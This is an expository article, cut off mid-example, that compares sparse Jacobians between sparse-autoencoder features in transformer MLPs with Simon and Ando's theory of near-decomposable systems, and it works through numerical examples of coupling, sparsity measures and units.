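# Sparse Jacobians between learned features as a test of weak coupling

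## Features, layers and the Jacobian between them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They often rewrite the network's internal state at each layer as a combination of learned features, where each feature ideally responds to one recognisable kind of input. They then use the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, to measure how the features at one layer depend on those at an earlier layer. Several groups have looked for features that make this matrix sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero or very small, in the hope that a network with few connections is easier to understand. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando published a similar result about dynamic systems in 1961. They showed that one can study such a system part by part if the coupling between its parts is weak, a condition called near-decomposability.

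### Activations, the MLP and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The intermediate values are the network's activations. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

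r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, m(i) is the output of the MLP, and r(0) is the vector that stands for the token at the start.

The MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix and adds a bias to get a longer vector, z = W₁x + b₁. It applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry of z separately, then uses a second matrix and bias to return to the original length, y = W₂φ(z) + b₂. The entries of φ(z) are the neurons. The simplest choice of φ is the ReLU, max(0, z). With the ReLU, a neuron is off when its entry of z is negative and otherwise equals that entry. Because of φ, the connections through an MLP vary from one input to the next. Without φ, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and a given change to the input would have the same effect on the output whatever the text.

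### Why features and not neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it difficult to use neurons as the units of study, even though the network comes already divided into them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

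The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of others. This interference is tolerable if few features are present at once. However, superposition cannot be the full explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features with perpendicular directions also produce polysemantic neurons if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

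The case against using neurons as units has weakened recently. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that about 200 neurons did so almost perfectly, roughly the number of learned features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together, and that choice alone made the neuron circuits about a hundred times larger. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, responds to "an" by promoting words that begin with a vowel. But groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for even a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out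 prompts, which may partly reflect the limits of the search. Most work on Jacobians still uses learned features, and how sparse the connections look will depend on that choice of units.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), independently, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The standard version has an encoder and a decoder:

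s = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_pre

The vector s holds the strengths of the features. Each row of W_enc is a feature's input direction. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the activation vector x to get a score, and sets negative scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's output direction, and the decoder adds up the columns, weighted by the strengths. Since s is much longer than x, the SAE could reproduce x in many ways. Training therefore minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero.

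The penalty has a side effect: it also shrinks the strengths that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by borrowing a device from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Their encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

s = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).

With k = 2 and scores of 0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 0.7, the first and fourth features are active, with strengths 0.9 and 2.1. The rest are inactive, even though 0.7 is close to 0.9. Because k sets the number of active features directly, there is no penalty to tune. k is typically small. In one public set of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, 16 of 32,768 features are active at each token (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

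A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the features the network uses. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible vector, but would explain nothing. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) use synthetic data, where the true features are known, to show that a dictionary can have almost no reconstruction loss and contain none of those features. A Jacobian between learned features may therefore not describe how the features the network uses affect each other.

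### Sparse features, dense connections

Suppose one SAE encodes the input of an MLP and another encodes its output, each with k = 32. Only 32 features are then active on each side for any token, but this does not guarantee that the computation between them is simple.

It need not be. Raising one input feature moves x along that feature's output direction, which generally has a component in every coordinate. W₁ spreads the movement over thousands of neurons, and W₂ gathers the response of those neurons into a change in y. The second encoder then compares this change with the input direction of each output feature, and two directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular. So each of the 32 active output features can depend on each of the 32 active input features, which makes 1,024 connections on a single token. Another token brings other features and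 other connections. Neither SAE's training objective contains anything to discourage this, since each SAE learns only to reconstruct its own vector. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, start from exactly this gap, and add a penalty on the connections themselves. (Transcoders, which replace the MLP with a wide, sparsely active imitation, are a different response.)

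### The Jacobian

To measure the connections, Farnik and colleagues treat the whole path as one function: take the input features' strengths, decode them into x, run the MLP, and encode y into the output features' strengths. The Jacobian J of this function has one row for each output feature and one column for each input feature. Its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative

J_ij = ∂(strength of output feature i) / ∂(strength of input feature j),

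computed at one particular input with the other strengths fixed. If J_ij is 0.4, raising input feature j by 0.01 raises output feature i by about 0.004.

Each row of the Jacobian lists how sensitive one output feature is to each input feature. If a row has only two large entries, its output feature is sensitive to just two input features on this input. Each column lists how strongly one input feature influences each output feature. Rows and columns can differ sharply in sparsity. For example, almost every row can have few large entries even though one column is full, because a single input feature affects every output feature.

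With 32,768 features on each side, the matrix has over a billion entries. TopK allows at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, fewer than one in a million, to be non-zero, whatever the MLP computes. A claim that the Jacobian is sparse is therefore only interesting if it concerns the block of active features. Farnik and colleagues remark that nothing in the method produces exact zeros in that block.

By the chain rule, this block is the product J = A D B. The matrix B = W₁W_dec maps input features to neurons, and A = W_encW₂ maps neurons to output features. Both use only the rows and columns that belong to active features. D is a diagonal matrix of the slope of φ at each neuron. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The weights behind A and B are fixed after training, while D depends on the input.

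This formula covers only the MLP. If the two SAEs read the residual stream before and after the MLP, the old vector also reaches the second SAE directly, because the MLP's output is added to it. The Jacobian is then the sum of the Jacobians of the two paths, as *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of sparse interaction between SAEs, describes. Li differentiates a whole layer, including attention, with the other token positions fixed. "The Jacobian between two layers" can therefore mean different matrices in different papers.

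### An example with two neurons

Consider an example with two input features, two ReLU neurons, and two output features that stay selected throughout. The matrix A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and B has rows (2, 0.1) and (0.3, 1). The first neuron responds mostly to the first input feature and the second neuron mostly to the second, with a little crossover. Each neuron has a bias of −0.5, so it stays off until its weighted input exceeds 0.5.

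At input strengths (1, 0.1), the neurons receive 1.51 and −0.1. Only the first neuron is on, so D has diagonal (1, 0) and J has rows (2, 0.1) and (0, 0). At strengths (1, 1), they receive 1.6 and 0.8. Both neurons are on, so D is the identity and J = AB has rows (2.15, 0.6) and (0.3, 1). The weights and the active input features are the same in both cases, but the first Jacobian has a row of zeros and the second has no zeros.

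The difference arises because each neuron that is on adds its own small matrix to J, its column of A times its row of B, while a neuron that is off adds nothing. A real MLP sums thousands of these matrices. Pythia's MLPs also use a smoothed version of the ReLU, whose slope changes gradually, so J changes gradually as well as abruptly.

The empty row in J describes only small changes around the first input. Raising the second input feature from 0.1 to 1 increases the second output feature from 0 to 0.8, where J predicts no change, because the second neuron switches on along the way. Farnik and colleagues concede that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse graph of dependences, although the converse holds. TopK also causes jumps when the set of active features changes. On five public pairs of SAEs, Li found that setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active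 at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The toy example cannot show how much this matters in trained networks, so it has to be measured there.

### Three ways to measure sparsity

In papers, a "sparse" Jacobian may mean one with few non-zero entries, few entries whose absolute value exceeds some threshold, or a small sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). These three measures disagree on the two-neuron example. The table includes the case where only the second neuron is on, as at input strengths (0.1, 1).

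| Neurons on | Rows of J | Non-zero entries | Entries above 0.2 | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0.1), (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Second | (0.15, 0.5), (0.3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Both | (2.15, 0.6), (0.3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4.05 |

The first matrix is the sparsest by either count, but the second is the sparsest by the L1 norm because its entries are small, even though none are zero.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) explains the problems with three measures of sparsity. A count of non-zero entries treats tiny and huge values alike, so noise ruins it, and its derivative gives a training procedure no useful information. Counting only the entries above a threshold deals with the noise, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. The L1 norm is easy to minimise, so it is used as a training penalty, but it can be the same whether values are concentrated in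 a few entries or spread more evenly. For example, (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both have an L1 norm of 9, although the first is more concentrated.

The threshold count and the L1 norm also change when every entry shrinks by the same factor. Dividing the last matrix in the table by ten lowers its L1 norm to 0.405 and leaves only one entry above 0.2, although the pattern of connections is the same. This matters in practice for Jacobians because a feature's strength has no natural unit. Doubling a feature's output direction and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles a whole column of J. Like Li, Farnik and colleagues fix the units by giving every output direction length one. They then train with the L1 norm and report the number of entries above 0.01, so they have to show separately that their Jacobians became sparser and not just smaller.

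Even a Jacobian that passes all of these tests may not give interpretability researchers what they want. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand the internal state of a large network unless it splits into independent components that can each be understood alone. Having few strong connections does not guarantee this independence. Two large entries in every row can be enough to connect all the features, and a thousand entries just under a threshold can have a large combined effect. Simon and Ando's theorem gives conditions under which weakly coupled parts can be studied separately. Does a sparse Jacobian similarly justify studying a network part by part?

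## What weak coupling implies in a nearly decomposable system

Simon and Ando's theorem is about systems that change over time. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates it with a building whose outside walls let no heat in or out. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle and from room to room. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but temperatures can still differ widely between rooms. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

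Simon describes the flow of heat by a matrix of coefficients r_ij, where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if a room wall does. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large coefficients in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. The coefficients outside the blocks are the coupling coefficients, and none exceeds some small number ε. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. If ε were 0, the matrix would be decomposable and the rooms would have no effect on each other.

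He concludes that each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Each room first settles at roughly the average of its cubicles' starting temperatures, whatever the other rooms are doing. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures change. Heat leaking through the room walls eventually brings all the rooms to a common temperature, so weak coupling does not make the parts permanently independent.

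Simon thought near decomposability was very rare among conceivable systems but common in nature. He mentioned the economy as an awkward case, because it divides fairly well into industries, but consumption has strong links to most of them and so belongs to no single block.

### The theorem

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved both conclusions for linear systems. They write the matrix as

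P = P* + εC,

where P* has square blocks on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, C is a fixed matrix that contains the pattern of the coupling, and ε sets its strength. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, works through the case of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states with fixed probabilities. The row vector x(t) then contains the probability of being in each state at step t, each row of P sums to 1, and x(t+1) = x(t)P. After t steps the starting vector has been through the same matrix t times, so x(t) = x(0)Pᵗ.

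The effect of repeatedly multiplying by P depends on its characteristic roots, also called eigenvalues. Each root λ has a pattern of values that P scales by λ, so a fraction λᵗ of the pattern remains after t steps. A pattern with root 1 does not fade, one with root 0.98 fades slowly, and one with root 0.4 is almost gone after five steps.

When ε = 0, probability never leaves a block, so every block has a root of exactly 1. The theorem needs each block to have only one such root, with a gap between it and the block's other roots. Because roots vary continuously with the entries of a matrix, a small ε moves them only a little. One root stays at 1, the leading roots of the remaining blocks slip just below 1, and all the others stay well below. The powers of P then split accordingly:

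Pᵗ = Z₁ + (sum over slow roots of λᵗZ) + (sum over fast roots of λᵗZ).

Each Z is a fixed matrix associated with one root, and Z₁ gives the long-run equilibrium. The number of slow roots is one less than the number of blocks. The fast roots describe the dynamics within blocks.

Simon and Ando proved that as ε shrinks, the Z matrices of the fast roots approach those of P*, so the blocks settle almost exactly as they would with no coupling. They also proved that for small ε, the entries leading into a block in the Z matrices of the slow roots are nearly in the proportions of that block's own equilibrium, and hardly depend on where in its block the process started. A settled block therefore keeps its internal proportions while its total rises or falls.

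The system goes through four stages: the blocks settle separately, they stay settled for a while, their totals shift while the proportions within each block hold, and finally the whole system reaches equilibrium. The time the blocks need to settle barely depends on ε, but the time before their totals shift noticeably grows without limit as ε falls, so for small enough ε the blocks always settle first. Fisher and Ando (1962) point out in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that how small ε must be depends on the accuracy one wants. Any standard of accuracy short of perfection can be met with some non-zero ε, but the theorem does not give its value.

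### An example with four states

Suppose a Markov chain has two blocks, one with states 1 and 2 and the other with states 3 and 4. Before coupling, each block has the transition rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). To couple them, we multiply both blocks by 1 − ε and split the remaining probability ε in each row evenly between the two states of the other block. With ε = 0.01, the first row of the transition matrix P is (0.693, 0.297, 0.005, 0.005).

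The roots are 1, 1 − 2ε = 0.98, and 0.4(1 − ε) = 0.396, which occurs twice. Simon and Ando assume that all roots are distinct, but a symmetric matrix like this one has the same expansion even with a repeated root. The root 0.98 corresponds to a difference between the blocks, and 0.396 corresponds to differences within them. After five steps, about 1% (0.396⁵) of a within-block difference remains, compared with about 90% (0.98⁵) of the between-block difference. If the process starts in state 1, the probabilities develop as follows.

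| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.471 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 200 | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

By step 5, states 1 and 2 have nearly equal probabilities, so one number is enough to describe each block. If p is the probability of being in the first block, its value at the next step is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). This gives 0.952 at step 5 and 0.682 at step 50, which match the table. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same process in terms of the matrix Pᵗ, whose rows become nearly identical within each diagonal block early on and across blocks only much later.

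The formula for p is more accurate in this example than in most systems, because both states of a block have the same chance of leaving it. Suppose instead that only states 1 and 3 have exits, each with probability 0.02. A settled block spends half its time in each state, so its average chance of exit is still 0.01 and the formula does not change. But the starting state now matters. After five steps, the first block holds 93.7% of the probability if the process started in state 1 and 96.7% if it started in state 2, while the formula gives 95.2% for both. The starting state stops affecting the balance within a block after a few steps, but the probability that has left the block by then takes a long time to return. The error is roughly proportional to the coupling, so exits ten times rarer would make it about ten times smaller.

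One number per block can also be enough to summarise a system when the coupling between blocks is strong. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, give a four-state chain whose two blocks lose 40% and 70% of their probability to each other at every step. The block totals still follow a two-state chain exactly, because all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to the other block, a property called lumpability. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, likewise treat having a good summary and having nearly separate parts as independent properties.

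### Small compared with what?

The coupling coefficients in the first version of the example are 0.005. Whether that is small depends on how fast the blocks settle. If ε stays at 0.01 but each block has the rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), its two states exchange probability slowly, and the roots become 1, 0.98 and 0.9702 (twice). After five steps, 86% of a within-block difference remains, along with 90% of a between-block difference, as before. The within-block difference never dies away while the between-block difference is still nearly intact. It takes about 152 steps to fall to 1%, and by then less than 5% of the between-block difference is left. For 90% of the between-block difference to remain at the point when the within-block difference has fallen to 1%, ε would have to be about 0.00023, over forty times smaller than before.

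A measure based only on exits from a block does not detect this. For example, Courtois defines the cohesiveness of a block as the long-run probability that a process that has stayed in the block so far will stay for the next step. Cohesiveness is 0.99 for both the fast and the slow blocks.

In *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, Iwasaki and Bhandari state the requirement for linear systems in general, using continuous time, where a pattern with root λ changes as exp(λt). Each block must have one slow root, and all the slow roots must be slower than all the other roots, a condition they credit to Courtois. In their example, four interacting species form two blocks of two. The coefficients within blocks go up to 50, and those between blocks are at most 0.003. The slow roots are −0.57 and −2.6, and the fast ones are −49.5 and −47.4. After 0.1 units of time, less than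 1% of the fast patterns remains, compared with 94% and 77% of the slow ones, and the population of each pair is then enough to recover the populations of both its species. A block with more than one slow root needs a summary variable for each, so the method still works but is less useful.

Whether two variables are independent thus depends on the time-scale. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, illustrates this with a bathtub model that Yumi Iwasaki and Simon published in 1994. Water runs in from a tap and out through a drain. Over a short time the depth is practically fixed, and it determines the pressure at the bottom, which determines the outflow. Over a longer time the depth rises or falls until outflow equals inflow, so the inflow alone determines the equilibrium outflow. Pouring in a bucket of water raises the outflow at once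 but doesn't change its equilibrium value, so depth influences outflow on the shorter time-scale but not on the longer one.

### Fixed variables and a repeated matrix

All of this assumes that the variables are already defined. For example, the cubicles are defined before anyone measures the heat flow between them. The grouping of variables into blocks may be unknown, but there are methods for finding it. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* presents an algorithm that searches for sets of states that the process rarely leaves. That algorithm still starts from a given list of states and their transition probabilities.

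A system can also have more than one correct grouping. Simon gives the example of chemical bonds ordered by strength. If the threshold is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the blocks are molecules, and weaker bonds link them into larger structures. Courtois shows that each level of such a hierarchy needs its own gap between timescales, so that the blocks at one level settle before those at the next begin to move. Some plausible groupings lack this gap. Shpak and colleagues applied the theorem to evolving populations, treating genotypes near the same fitness peak as a block. They found that a low enough mutation rate separated the timescales for a wide range of fitness landscapes, but only for certain groupings, and that genetic recombination made the separation hard to obtain.

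The theorem also requires every step to apply the same matrix. Let P be the four-state matrix with ε = 0.01, and let R be the same matrix with the states regrouped so that its blocks are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both are nearly decomposable. Ten steps of P leave 82% of the difference between its blocks. Ten steps that alternate between P and R leave less than 1% of any difference, because the difference between P's blocks, which P shrinks slowly, is a difference within R's blocks, which R shrinks quickly. A sequence of weakly coupled steps can therefore mix all the states quickly if the blocks differ from one step to the next. This matters for any comparison with a neural network, because its layers differ.

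### How large the error is

The theorem does not establish how accurate the approximation is at a given strength of coupling. Courtois (1975) addressed this question in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*. The accuracy depends on the degree of coupling and on the conditioning and indecomposability of the blocks.

Dayar and Stewart define the degree of coupling as the largest total probability with which any one state leaves its block in one step. Because it is a total, many tiny coefficients can add up. A state with a probability of 0.0001 of moving to each of a thousand outside states has a 10% chance of leaving its block, and Dayar and Stewart expect the degree of coupling in a nearly decomposable chain to be below 10%. A bound on the individual coefficients, like Simon's ε, would make the same chain look very weakly coupled. In a matrix of fixed size,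 the two measures go to zero together, so the distinction doesn't affect the theorem, but it can greatly affect the error in an actual system.

Conditioning measures how far a block's roots and equilibrium shift when its entries change slightly. In a badly conditioned block, even weak coupling can have a large effect. Indecomposability measures how far a block is from splitting into smaller blocks. It is low for the slowly mixing blocks above, since each is close to being two separate states. *Decomposability* (Courtois, 1977), a book on queues and computer systems, develops these ideas into a criterion for whether a system is nearly decomposable.

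Dayar and Stewart reproduce an eight-state matrix from Courtois, with blocks of three, two and three states and a degree of coupling of 0.001. Apart from the eigenvalue near 1 that each block has, the largest eigenvalue of any block taken separately is about 0.75. Differences within blocks therefore fall below 1% of their initial size in 17 steps, by which time at most 1.7% of the probability has left any block. The two time scales are well separated, even though many entries inside the blocks are as small as 0.1.

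According to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), the error in the long-run probabilities is proportional to the degree of coupling when the coupling is weak. Courtois's 1975 paper gives a procedure for computing estimates to second order in ε. In *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, Michel and Siegle also bound the error before equilibrium, by bounding how much each step can add to it.

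These results assume that one knows the coupling coefficients and includes them in the aggregate system. Omitting them, or getting them slightly wrong, is more serious. *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* concludes that the long-run distribution of a weakly coupled chain is quite sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Weak couplings have a negligible effect in the short run, but they determine how the probability eventually divides between the blocks. In the four-state example, if the first block's probability of exit is 0.02 instead of 0.01, its share of the probability after five steps drops from 95% to 91%, but its long-run share drops from a half to a third. If one deletes the coupling, a process that starts in the first block stays there forever, so the predicted share is always 100%. This is close to the correct 95% after five steps, but twice the correct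 long-run share.

### Coupling that is weak in only one direction

Fisher and Ando consider systems in which influence runs strongly one way and only weakly back. They distinguish these from "nearly completely decomposable" systems, where the coupling is weak in both directions. One of their examples is a series of arms races. The countries in a later race may respond to the weapons held in an earlier one, while the countries in the earlier race barely respond to the later one. A single country with a strong link of this kind puts the system in the one-directional class.

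P* now has zeros on only one side of its diagonal blocks, and ε multiplies the small entries that replace those zeros. Courtois reported in 1971 that Ando and Fisher had proved in 1963 that much of the theorem still holds. In the short run one can ignore the weak feedback, and in the long run one can analyse its influence through aggregate variables. The parts are less independent than those of Simon's building, however, because one can study the earlier race alone for a while but always needs to know what happens in it to study the later one.

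The strong links also affect how weak the feedback has to be. Consider two variables that each keep half of their value at every step. The first adds f times its value to the second, and the second adds 0.001 times its value to the first. The roots are 0.5 ± √(0.001f). With f = 2 they are about 0.54 and 0.46, so the feedback has shifted them by far more than 0.001. With f above 250 the larger root exceeds 1, and the system grows without limit. The shift depends on the product of the feedback and forward coefficients, which is the strength of the whole loop.

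### Nonlinear systems

The original theorems cover linear systems, as Fisher and Ando noted. Fisher (1963) soon obtained similar long-run results for a nonlinear model of prices, in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*. Bousquet and Slotine (2015) gave a more general result in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*.

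They require the parts to be contracting, which means that any two trajectories of the same part approach each other exponentially, so that the part forgets where it started. This takes over the job that well-separated roots do in the linear case. The whole building in Simon's example is not contracting, because its total heat never changes and two buildings with different amounts of heat never become alike. Bousquet and Slotine therefore change variables. For a building with two floors of two rooms each, x stands for the temperature differences between rooms on the same floor and y for the difference between the floors' averages. The equations have the form

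dx/dt = f(x, y) + ε δf(x, y)

dy/dt = ε g(y) + ε δg(x, y).

Without coupling, x falls quickly to zero and y does not move. The terms δf and δg are the disturbances that the coupling introduces.

The result needs f to contract in x for every value of y, at some rate β_f, and g to contract in y at some rate β_g. The slow variable must stay bounded, and the disturbances may grow no faster than in proportion to x and y. If ordinary distance is enough to show the contraction, the coupling must also satisfy

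ε < β_f / (a + bc/β_g),

where a and b limit how strongly δf grows with x and with y, and c limits how strongly δg grows with x. Once the initial transient has passed, x stays within a distance of order ε from zero, and y stays equally close to the path one would predict from the floor averages alone. The product bc is again the strength of a loop, from the slow variable to the fast ones and back. The threshold is proportional to β_f, so if the rooms on each floor take twice as long to even out, the permitted coupling is half as large.

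Bousquet and Slotine also qualify Simon's phrase about blocks influencing each other "in an aggregate way". In their analysis, a block acts on the others through the values its variables have settled to. For the others to respond only to an average over the block, the connections would also need a particular pattern, which their weakness does not guarantee.

One test of the threshold used a simulated building with an air conditioner wired backwards, so that it pushes heat from the colder of two rooms to the warmer. The threshold for this building is √2/7, or about 0.2. At half that value, the simulated temperatures followed the prediction. At two and a half times the threshold, the building had several equilibria, where the approximation predicts only one, and at five times the threshold it was often unstable. Being below the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for the approximation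 to hold, so a system somewhat above it may still behave like the sum of its parts.

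## Mathematical comparison: when a sparse Jacobian amounts to weak coupling

Simon and Ando split the matrix of a dynamic system into strong blocks and weak coupling between them. One can split a Jacobian in the same way. Assign every input feature and every output feature to a block, and write

J = B + E,

where B holds the entries that link features in the same block and E holds the entries that cross between blocks. The entries of E correspond to the coupling coefficients. The largest sum of their absolute values along any row or column corresponds to the degree of coupling. Weak coupling then means that E is small compared with B, while sparsity means that most entries of J are zero or tiny, wherever they are.

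Nobody seems to have published an account of how a sparse Jacobian relates to weak coupling. The nearest thing is a comment on the forum LessWrong, *computing natural abstractions linear approximation*. If a network's inputs vary randomly with covariance matrix Σ, its linearised outputs have covariance JΣJᵀ, and the comment proposes treating blocks in that matrix as modules. But outputs can be uncorrelated and still share all their inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated, although each depends on both. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) lists many principles that resemble its own condition for separating concepts, including the one behind community detection in networks, but not near-decomposability. Most of the comparison therefore rests on short derivations from the definitions, and results from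 the literature are cited by author.

### Sparse Jacobians without blocks

Suppose a layer has n input features and n output features, and each output reads three inputs chosen at random. With n = 32,768, fewer than one in 10,000 entries of the Jacobian is non-zero. If we divide the inputs into two halves and put each output in the half that contains most of its inputs, the probability that all three of an output's inputs are in the same half is about 1/4. Otherwise, one of its three links crosses the boundary, so a typical split cuts about 25% of all links.

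A carefully chosen split can cut fewer links, but not arbitrarily few. There are fewer than 2ⁿ ways to halve the inputs. For any one of them, the probability that fewer than 18% of the outputs have a link across the boundary is below 2^(−1.03n). The probability that this happens for at least one split is therefore below 2^(−0.03n), which is negligible for large n. So in almost every network of this kind, even the best split cuts at least 6% of the links. This bound stays the same as n grows, even though the matrix becomes sparser.

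The 6% is also an average, but the degree of coupling depends on the worst case. If an output's three links are equally strong and one crosses the boundary, the output gets a third of its influence from the other half, well above Dayar and Stewart's 10%.

The same number of links could instead form separate blocks of three inputs and three outputs, with each output depending on all three inputs in its own block and no others. Every row and column of the Jacobian would have three non-zero entries. No count of non-zero entries can distinguish this network from one in which each output's three links are spread out.

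### Blocks without sparsity

A system can also have nearly separate blocks and a dense Jacobian. For example, 32 active features on each side could form two blocks of 16, with Jacobian entries of 0.1 inside the blocks and 0.001 outside. No entry is zero, and half exceed 0.01. But the outside entries in each row add up to 0.016, 1% of the 1.6 inside the block. Simon's scheme depends on the strength of interactions, not their number. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) applies the scheme to networks and likewise ranks interactions by order of magnitude.

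A threshold ignores small entries, but their combined effect can matter. If a row has one large entry and 31 entries of 0.009, only the large one passes a threshold of 0.01. In the worst case, where the 31 small entries all have the same sign and their input features all rise by one unit, their combined effect is 0.279. With random signs, it would typically be about 0.05.

Entries of this size occur in the SAEs that Farnik and colleagues trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, where the median pair of features had a mean absolute entry of 0.0087, just under their threshold. For layer 15 of the larger Pythia-410m, the median was about 0.0007, and 31 such entries would add up to only about 0.02. These medians give rare pairs of features the same weight as common ones, so they do not show how large the total is on a typical token. Measuring that would require adding up the small entries token by token.

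### Units

Changing the units of the features changes the size of the entries. If we multiply the strength of input feature j by s_j and the strength of output feature i by t_i, and adjust the directions to compensate, the entries become

J′_ij = t_i J_ij / s_j.

Changing the units of the features leaves zero entries at zero but can move any other entry across a threshold. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.005) and (0.8, 0.004) has two entries above 0.01. If we measure the second input in units 200 times as large, the rows become (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8), and all four entries exceed 0.01. Dividing the L1 norm by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) removes the effect of shrinking the whole matrix, but not the effect of rescaling one input. In this example the ratio rises from 1.41 to 1.99, close to the maximum of 2 for four entries, even though the function has not changed.

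Some matrices keep their structure in any units. For a 2×2 matrix, the ratio J₁₁J₂₂ / (J₁₂J₂₁) stays the same when the units change, because the scale factors cancel. The ratio is 1 for the matrix above, so that matrix looked sparse only because of the units chosen. For the matrix with rows (1, 0.005) and (0.008, 0.8), the ratio is 20,000, so no choice of units can make both off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones.

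For larger matrices it is more practical to measure each feature by how much it varies. Let σ_j be the standard deviation of a feature's strength over the tokens on which it is active, and define

C_ij = J_ij σ_j / σ_i.

C_ij is the number of standard deviations by which output i changes when input j changes by one standard deviation. Rescaling a feature changes its σ by the same factor, so C stays the same. One can then measure the coupling of output i by dividing the sum of |C_ij| over the inputs outside its block by the sum over all inputs. The same calculation for column j measures the share of input j's influence that falls outside its block.

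Farnik and colleagues fix the units by requiring output directions to have length one, but one feature can still vary far more than another. For the same matrix J, the two inputs above are equally influential if the first typically varies by one unit and the second by 200, but the second hardly matters if both vary by one unit.

### Features chosen to make the matrix sparse

Unlike the cubicles in Simon's building, an SAE's features are a product of training, and a training penalty can choose them precisely because they make the Jacobian sparse. For a linear map this is always possible. Consider

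y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂.

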